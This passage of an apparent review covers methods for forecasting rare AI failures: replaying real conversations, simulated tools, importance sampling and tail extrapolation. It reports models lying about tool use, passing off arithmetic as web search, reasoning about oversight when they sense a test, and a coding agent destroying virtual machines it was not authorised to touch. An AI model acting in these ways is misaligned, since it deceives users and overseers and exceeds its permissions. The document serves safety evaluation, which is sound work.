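Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They scored the new forecasts, which were therefore blind but not made before the release.

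Three releases and 20 categories gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are over a hundred times more common than others and almost any sensible forecast will get their order roughly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of a little under 0.9 for OpenAI's forecasts, and about the same when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecasts.

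A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which failures will become more common. OpenAI's existing check uses difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. The researchers could compare replay with this check on nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the three releases, their rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay was right about 84% of changes this large.

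Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not indicate a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replay's successes on extremism were also weak evidence. For GPT-5.1, the replayed rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000, which is roughly one extra flagged reply in a sample of about 200,000.

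### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that every failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than this, and the GPT-5.4 results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Williams and colleagues give the rates per 100,000 replies, and these six show how uneven the forecasts were:

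| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The verdict depends partly on the scoring rule. If a grader flags K of N replies, a forecast rate p scores

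−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The score measures how surprising the count would be if the forecast were true. Common failures dominate the average, because forecasting half the true rate costs about a hundred times as much for a failure at 300 in 100,000 as for one at 3 in 100,000. Replay's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking then accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

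Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage, because it selects the categories where the no-change assumption is known to be wrong. A developer also can't make that selection before release, when nobody knows which rates will change. Still, a replay would have given a clear warning about GPT-5.4 lying about its tools, which a developer who assumes no change could never get.

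Replay estimated the production rate more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected a mistake after seeing the outcomes. The mistake had made the difficult prompts look worse, and p was 0.006 before the correction. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage because they yield scores on hard cases instead of production rates. To convert the scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line in each category to data from just three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

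### Calculator hacking, found and then underestimated

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser and passes it off as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on GPT-5.1's replayed replies, so a replay would have revealed it before release. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

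One success is weak evidence of how sensitive the audit is, particularly as calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, and the researchers calculated how common a new behaviour could be and still go undetected. They assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. At a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, the expected count is 20 and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. Allowing for ten behaviours, the chance of missing any at that rate or above is at most 5%. This limit is nearly seven times higher than the one the rule of three would give for a failure known in advance and checked for by a perfect grader. It also depends on the assumption that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times, which the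 researchers did not test.

Replay was much less accurate in predicting the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The forecast was a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 in 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. At a billion responses a day, the developer would have expected 17,000 cases and got 352,000. Chance cannot explain an error this large, because in a replay of 200,000 conversations the forecast corresponds to about three flagged replies, whereas the actual rate would have produced about 70.

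An audit needs only a few examples to discover a behaviour, but it can estimate the behaviour's rate only if the replay reproduces, in the right proportion, the conditions that cause it.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. They write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own. Then

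forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate].

The numerator and denominator of the first ratio use the same model and replay environment, so apart from sampling noise, only the change in traffic can move it away from 1. In the second ratio the traffic is the same, so the difference comes from the environment. If the change in traffic doubles the forecast and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

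The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most that much of the calculator-hacking error, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the production system, and say they have since fixed this.

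The age of the conversations also matters. In the median category, failure rates varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations available, rather than drawing them from a long period as the researchers did.

A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and comparing the resulting rates with its known production rates. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the document released with the model in 2026, OpenAI reports doing this with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared the replay of the largest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay of GPT-5.5 rather than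 with its production rates. If the environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct.

From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses to mental-health problems would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. It found no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this result is reassuring only if the repaired replay can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to have it.

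Continuing to check forecasts after release has proved harder. OpenAI estimated rates for GPT-5.5 by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations. By the time of the GPT-5.6 system card, it had changed the replay software too much to fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's production rates.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and they may behave differently when they detect one. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replay should reduce the problem, because the prefixes come from real conversations.

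Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, replays of those conversations through the same model, and several standard tests. A separate run of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other graders checked GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the work.

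| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The standard tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

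The replay is clearly much closer to real use than the standard tests. But this experiment used the same model for the original conversations and the new replies. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older one, and it might recognise the replay from the change of style. The chain-of-thought measures also miss cases where the model recognises the replay but doesn't write that down. Even if recognition is rare on average, it could be frequent in the few conversations where misbehaviour would matter most.

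### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending network requests. Rebuilding everything those calls depended on is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

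Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 did the replay and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. To make its responses realistic, the simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get the same result, including a failed connection;
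- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A model based on GPT-5.4 then judged which of two endings to the same task was real and which was replayed. Without the aids, it mistook the replayed ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge, and a better judge might notice more differences. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge that model's own replay, it chose the replayed ending 42% of the time. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they do not show that the simulator got worse.

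The GPT-5.6 replay indicated that Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The similar increases are not an independent test of the replay's forecasts, because some of the replayed prefixes came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a similar simulation on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

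### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have a given failure less often, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

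Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in production, even though the conversations were at least a year older than the behaviour. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools than for the others. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so its good match for GPT-5.1 was not typical. WildChat contains little work with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

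Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. In tests by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. The effect was larger for some failures: Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident reply does not show how much doubt the model's reasoning contained.

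Researchers can also use a public collection to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. The resulting ranking nearly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations (rank correlation 0.97 across the 11 models in both). This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about a model's behaviour in high-stakes situations, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common, minor faults may drive both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, although replacing GPT-5.4 with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

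### Failures that replay misses

The forecasting study left out much of the variety that makes rare failures hard to find. Besides the exclusions already described, it omitted temporary chats, employees' conversations and those of anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Other companies' products reach the model through an interface called the API, and the missing API traffic would include the beekeepers' service and the piano tuners' product. Replaying ChatGPT conversations could reveal a fault that all uses share, but not one that depends on a particular company's system prompt or documents.

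Each replay also produces only one new reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new one. Suppose a new model is slightly too quick to agree, and users respond by making bolder claims, which it also agrees with. A replay would reveal the slight over-agreement at the start but not where the conversation ends up. In preliminary experiments with several turns, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in the average accuracy of their forecasts, but this may not hold for failures that build up slowly.

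Old conversations cannot contain uses that don't exist yet. If a new model is the first that can control a computer, earlier conversations won't include that use. People also change what they ask for as they learn what a model can do, and events, seasons and new products change the mix of requests. The forecasts held up reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but those models had broadly similar abilities. The researchers caution against treating the results as evidence for a release that adds a major new ability.

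The last limitation is sample size. By the rule of three, a developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure at least once, which is more than 20 times as many as the whole study used.

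## Estimating failure rates too small to sample directly

The rarer a failure is, the more responses a developer must randomly sample to measure its rate with the same relative precision. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of responses needed for a small failure rate p as n ≈ p/ε², where ε is the standard error the developer will accept. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a standard error of 10% of that rate, ε is 1 in 100,000 and n is a million. That sample would contain about 100 failures, which is roughly the number needed to measure any low rate this precisely. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need a billion responses, more than 700 times as many as in OpenAI's whole forecasting study.

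Other methods need far fewer responses because they make failures more common in the sample by a known amount, then correct for this, much as Pinterest does when it samples risky posts more often.

### Rare queries and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because the model seldom fails on any one query. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that the model fails when it answers that query once. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across the queries the model receives.

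Mistakes about the obscure veterinary drug were rare because few people asked about it, while mistakes about painkillers were rare because the model usually answered correctly. Someone who repeats the painkiller question often enough will see a mistake, but they have to vary the question to find the mistake about the veterinary drug.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem for language models under the name low probability estimation. They start with a model M, a distribution of inputs D, and a test C that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

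Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton made their models always choose the most likely next token (a token is a word or part of a word). The same input therefore always gave the same output, and a failure could be rare only because few inputs caused it. Several later studies instead keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random replies to it fail.

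### Weighting replies from an altered model

Importance sampling is the most common way to make this estimate. The developer draws replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. They then weight each failing reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. With k replies x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered copy gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 if not. The copy produces reply x with probability q(x), so q(x) cancels in the expected value, leaving the probability that the original model gives a flagged reply.

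Suppose the original model fails on a certain query once in 10,000 replies and the altered copy fails once in five. If the copy makes every failing reply 2,000 times as likely, each failing reply gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be failures. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million replies to get the same standard error.

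That example is ideal because all the weights are equal. In practice they vary widely, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the copy makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely, it makes the reply about 17,000 times as likely. A few replies with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. The developer therefore wants a copy that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original.

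### Estimates for single queries

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give harmful replies. The 313 harmful requests came from a standard test set and used no jailbreaks. When each model gave its single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 random replies per request, at least one reply had been flagged as harmful for 74.0% of the requests with Llama and 17.9% with Olmo.

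Some of those flags may be false alarms. If the grader, which is also a model, wrongly flagged one sound reply in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. Importance sampling still has this problem because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, but it leaves far fewer replies for a person to check.

Angell and colleagues made the altered copy by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing, so that it refused less often. They had two ways to keep the copy close to the original. They could blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or they could write the first part of the reply with the copy and the rest with the original, so that the later tokens did not affect the weight. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used them for all the requests.

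Angell and colleagues report that the new method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is useful but far smaller than in the ideal example. The evidence is also weaker at the lowest rates. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary replies per request, and at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The main comparison left out requests with a reference value of zero, which excluded many of the rarest failures, including cases where the new method might have been badly wrong.

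They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer. They again chose questions likely to cause the fault, because it would have been too rare on typical questions to check the estimates.

Rewording a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to get round the models' safeguards. For one request about xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

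Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so the researchers checked the worst paraphrases with plain sampling. They drew 100 replies per query for 100 of the requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 11% and 61%. The effect is real, so an accurate rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate when another user words the same request differently.

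The very low estimates are less reliable. For another request, the estimated rate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling. The true rate may be that low, or the estimate may be too low because the altered copy failed in ways the original almost never does and missed the original's more likely failures.

### Failures the altered copy misses

In principle, importance sampling is correct on average if the altered copy can produce every failing reply that the original can. But a single estimate is still unreliable if the copy produces some of those replies very rarely. Suppose the original model fails in one way with a probability of 6 in 100,000 and in another with a probability of 4 in 100,000. The copy fails in the first way once in five replies, but in the second way only once in 100,000.

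In 99.5% of runs with 500 replies, the second failure never appears. The estimate is then about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low, even though its calculated standard error is only about 9%. In the remaining runs, the second failure usually appears once, with a weight of 4, and raises the estimate to about 0.8%, roughly 80 times the true rate. The average over all runs equals the true rate, but the estimate from any single run is far from it.

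*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Pushing a model towards failure can worsen under-coverage, the paper notes, because the altered copy may settle on a few failures that are easy to find. A developer can monitor the effective sample size, which falls when weights are uneven, and Yang and colleagues use it to adjust their copy's training. But in the example, every failure in a typical run has the same weight, so this check would not reveal the problem. Running the method again with the same copy would usually give the same wrong answer.

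A better test uses failures whose rates are already known. Yang and colleagues used two small models to test more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, the rarest about one in a billion. They trained the altered copy by changing its parameters, guided by a smooth score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. This training needs no examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues' method needs them to tune its settings.

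For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each estimate for events rarer than one in 10 million took 128 replies after training. On average, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. At a billion responses a day, a failure with a true rate of one in 100 million would happen about 10 times a day, and that range would run from 0.6 to 160. This is precise enough to distinguish such a failure from one that happens thousands of times a day, but not to show whether a small fix has worked.

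Most of these tests use events chosen because their probabilities are easy to verify. A coding agent could commit a harmful act in many more ways, and nobody has a list of them to check the copy against.

### Searching for rare inputs

When a failure is rare because the inputs that cause it are rare, the developer can alter the distribution of queries instead of the model. The same formula applies, where p(x) and q(x) are now the probabilities of drawing query x from the original and altered distributions.

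Wu and Hilton tested this on three very small models with one to four layers. They drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" was the model choosing a particular token next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

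One importance-sampling method changed each token of the input independently. The other made a chain of small changes to the whole input, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination. Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, but it is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion.

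Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, which works even when no sample fails. In their main version, they split each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumed that the parts were independent. They combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many of these would produce the target token. This method was more accurate than plain sampling but usually less accurate than importance sampling. Uncorrelated parts may not be independent, and if a failure depends on how they interact, the artificial samples can give the wrong rate.

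Kim and colleagues studied a more familiar task, school mathematics problems, using nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated about 100,000 problems from each template and gave them to three fairly small models. They counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers to the same problem was wrong. Voting removes many one-off mistakes, so the remaining failures are mostly due to particular inputs.

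The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came when one fraction was 2/7, out of 31 possible values. In another template, 81% of failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when a field had an area of 35. The model repeatedly got some multiplications wrong, including 35 × 43.

Kim and colleagues use such patterns to choose which problems to test. Over ten rounds, they first draw every value equally often, then find which values appear in the failures and draw those more often. They also keep between 10% and 50% of the draws uniform. With 10% uniform, no problem can have a weight above 10. A failure in a neglected region therefore cannot distort the estimate as badly as the weight of 4 did in the earlier example, where typical weights were below 0.001. If the neglected region is very small, though,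 the uniform draws may miss it too.

The best result, a 156-fold saving over uniform sampling, was exceptional. The median saving was about 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template that still had failures under the largest majority votes, when 10% of draws were uniform. In one case, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of problems and the failures were spread out, there was no saving.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues estimated was about 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times as high. In nine other combinations they found no failures and could only give an upper bound. These cases are difficult because the method adjusts its sampling only after a failure occurs. If the first round contains none, there is no new information to guide the second. The method can measure a known weakness with far fewer samples than plain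 sampling, but the developer still has to find that weakness by plain sampling.

### Approaching a rare failure in stages

Some failures have degrees. A reply can be slightly too long, very long or endless, and a developer can use the milder cases to reach the severe ones. Sequential splitting does this by writing a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage).

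The vertical bar means "given that the previous stage has occurred". If each of four probabilities is 0.1, their product is 1 in 10,000. The developer can measure each probability with a moderate sample, whereas a direct count would need a sample of about a million.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a system called RareTrap on this principle. One of the failures they studied was a reply of 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing time. RareTrap first sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The length of the shortest of these 100 replies is the threshold for the first stage. RareTrap then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts and accepts a change only if the new reply still passes the threshold. When it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the 100 with the longest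 replies and repeats the process.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the last stage, 33.5% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. RareTrap used 3,700 queries. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match it. The real error is probably larger, because many prompts in a stage are slight variations on the same few earlier prompts.

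These rates do not estimate how often the failure occurs in deployment, as Eshra and colleagues warn. RareTrap generates each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second, usually small, model. Few users would write such prompts, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them at the first stage. Multiplying the rate for Claude by a billion daily responses would give a meaningless figure of 335,000 endless replies a day.

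The choice of the second model also matters. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, an Nvidia model, the estimated rate of endless replies was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Models can still be compared if their prompts all come from the same distribution. When the small Qwen model generated the prompts, the estimated rates for ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. But a model that ranks well on random strings of tokens may not rank well on users' questions.

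Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four configurations, with five runs of each. The average estimate was within the plain sample's 95% interval in all four. They make no claim about accuracy at rates too low for that comparison, where a developer would most need the method.

Splitting can fail at an early stage if the worst failures do not resemble the milder ones. Suppose one product code sends a model into an endless loop, but similar codes get a five-word answer. Unless the first sample contains that code, RareTrap will keep prompts that lead to long essays and vary those. Adding more stages won't help, because they all build on the prompts kept at the first one.

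Text is also hard to change gradually, since replacing one word can change the whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by searching over the model's activations instead of its text. That requires access to the model's internals, while RareTrap needs only prompts and replies.

### Rare replies and the choice of score

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also used a graded score, but they kept the prompt fixed and looked for rare replies. Their model had only eight million parameters and wrote children's stories. They gave it the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros and asked how often the next 100 tokens would be very hard to read. Their score was a standard readability index, which rises with the number of letters per word and words per sentence.

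Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, each story x appears with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(−λ × score(x)).

A negative λ biases sampling towards stories that are hard to read. Dorman and colleagues used ten strengths of bias in each direction, then combined and reweighted the results to recover the model's ordinary distribution. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million stories directly. Each approach used a little over 400 million tokens per score.

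The biased sampling reached scores that never appeared in the direct sample, and its relative uncertainty was much smaller for the rarest stories. But doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest stories by almost as much as the estimates themselves. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, although the narrow intervals would suggest greater precision.

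The stories that the index rated hardest to read did not contain difficult vocabulary. In one, the model gave a character a name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the index counted it as one extremely long word. This was a real fault in the model, but not one that a person worried about reading age would have had in mind. The more strongly a search favours high scores, the more likely it is to find replies that score high without showing the intended failure.

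Many serious failures have no obvious score. A coding agent either deletes the customer's database or does not, and a reply that leads up to the deletion may look like routine work. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smooth substitute score that correlates with the failure. Even with a score, a search that makes local changes may never reach an isolated group of failing replies. When Yang and colleagues tested the method using known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

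Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without training an altered one. While the model writes many replies, they pause at intervals and shift computation towards the partial replies that seem most likely to fail. If a developer continues one partial reply in ten copies, each copy counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate stays correct on average. They use the model's activations to judge which partial replies are likely to fail, so if the activations give no early sign of a failure, the extra computation goes to the wrong replies.

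### From one known failure to a rate in production

All these methods require the developer to define the failure before starting. Before anyone had noticed calculator hacking, for example, nobody could have built a copy of the model that did it more often, or a score that rose as a reply came closer to it. The developer could grade the altered copy's replies again for some other failure, since the weights are still valid. But making a copy refuse less often wouldn't necessarily make it misuse its browser more often, so its replies could contain far too few cases of that misuse to estimate the rate reliably.

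Even a developer who knows the failure has to choose which queries to test. At 500 replies per query, estimating the elicitation probability of 100,000 queries would take 50 million replies. To estimate only the overall rate, the developer could draw many queries from real traffic, take one reply to each from the altered copy, and average the weighted results. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating rates on realistic queries as future work. They have not yet extended their method to conversations with several turns or to models that reason before replying, which make up much of current use.

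This combined approach can also miss failures caused by rare queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 19%, like the worst paraphrase for Phi-4, and the rest almost never fail. The overall failure rate is 1.9 in a million, or 1,900 failures a day at a billion responses a day. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, and the estimate will then be close to zero even if the elicitation probability of every sampled query is exactly right. The developer has to extrapolate from the sampled queries to estimate how often the others cause failures.

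## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures, but some of those queries will have been more likely to cause one than others. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest of them to forecast how risky the worst queries will be after release. If the chance that a query causes a failure (its elicitation probability) rises steadily from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, the trend may continue to the riskiest one in a million, which the test was too small to include.

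### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. It has four steps:

1. The developer draws test queries from the same distribution that the model will face after release, and measures each query's elicitation probability p.
2. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. They then fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
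4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The equation printed in the paper has log n − b where it should have log n + b.

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but taking logarithms twice spreads them over the whole number line. The forecast therefore never exceeds 1, however far the developer extends the fitted line.

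The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share of values above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They acknowledge that a small test may not include values extreme enough for the pattern to hold.

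For example, the riskiest 1% of queries in a test might begin at p = 0.001 and the riskiest 0.1% at p = 0.01. Then −log p is 6.91 at one query in 100 and 4.61 at one in 1,000, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

| Queries (n) | −log p | p of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (from the test) |
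| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Here a is about −5.7 and b about −15.6. With the printed equation, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.99 instead of 0.05.

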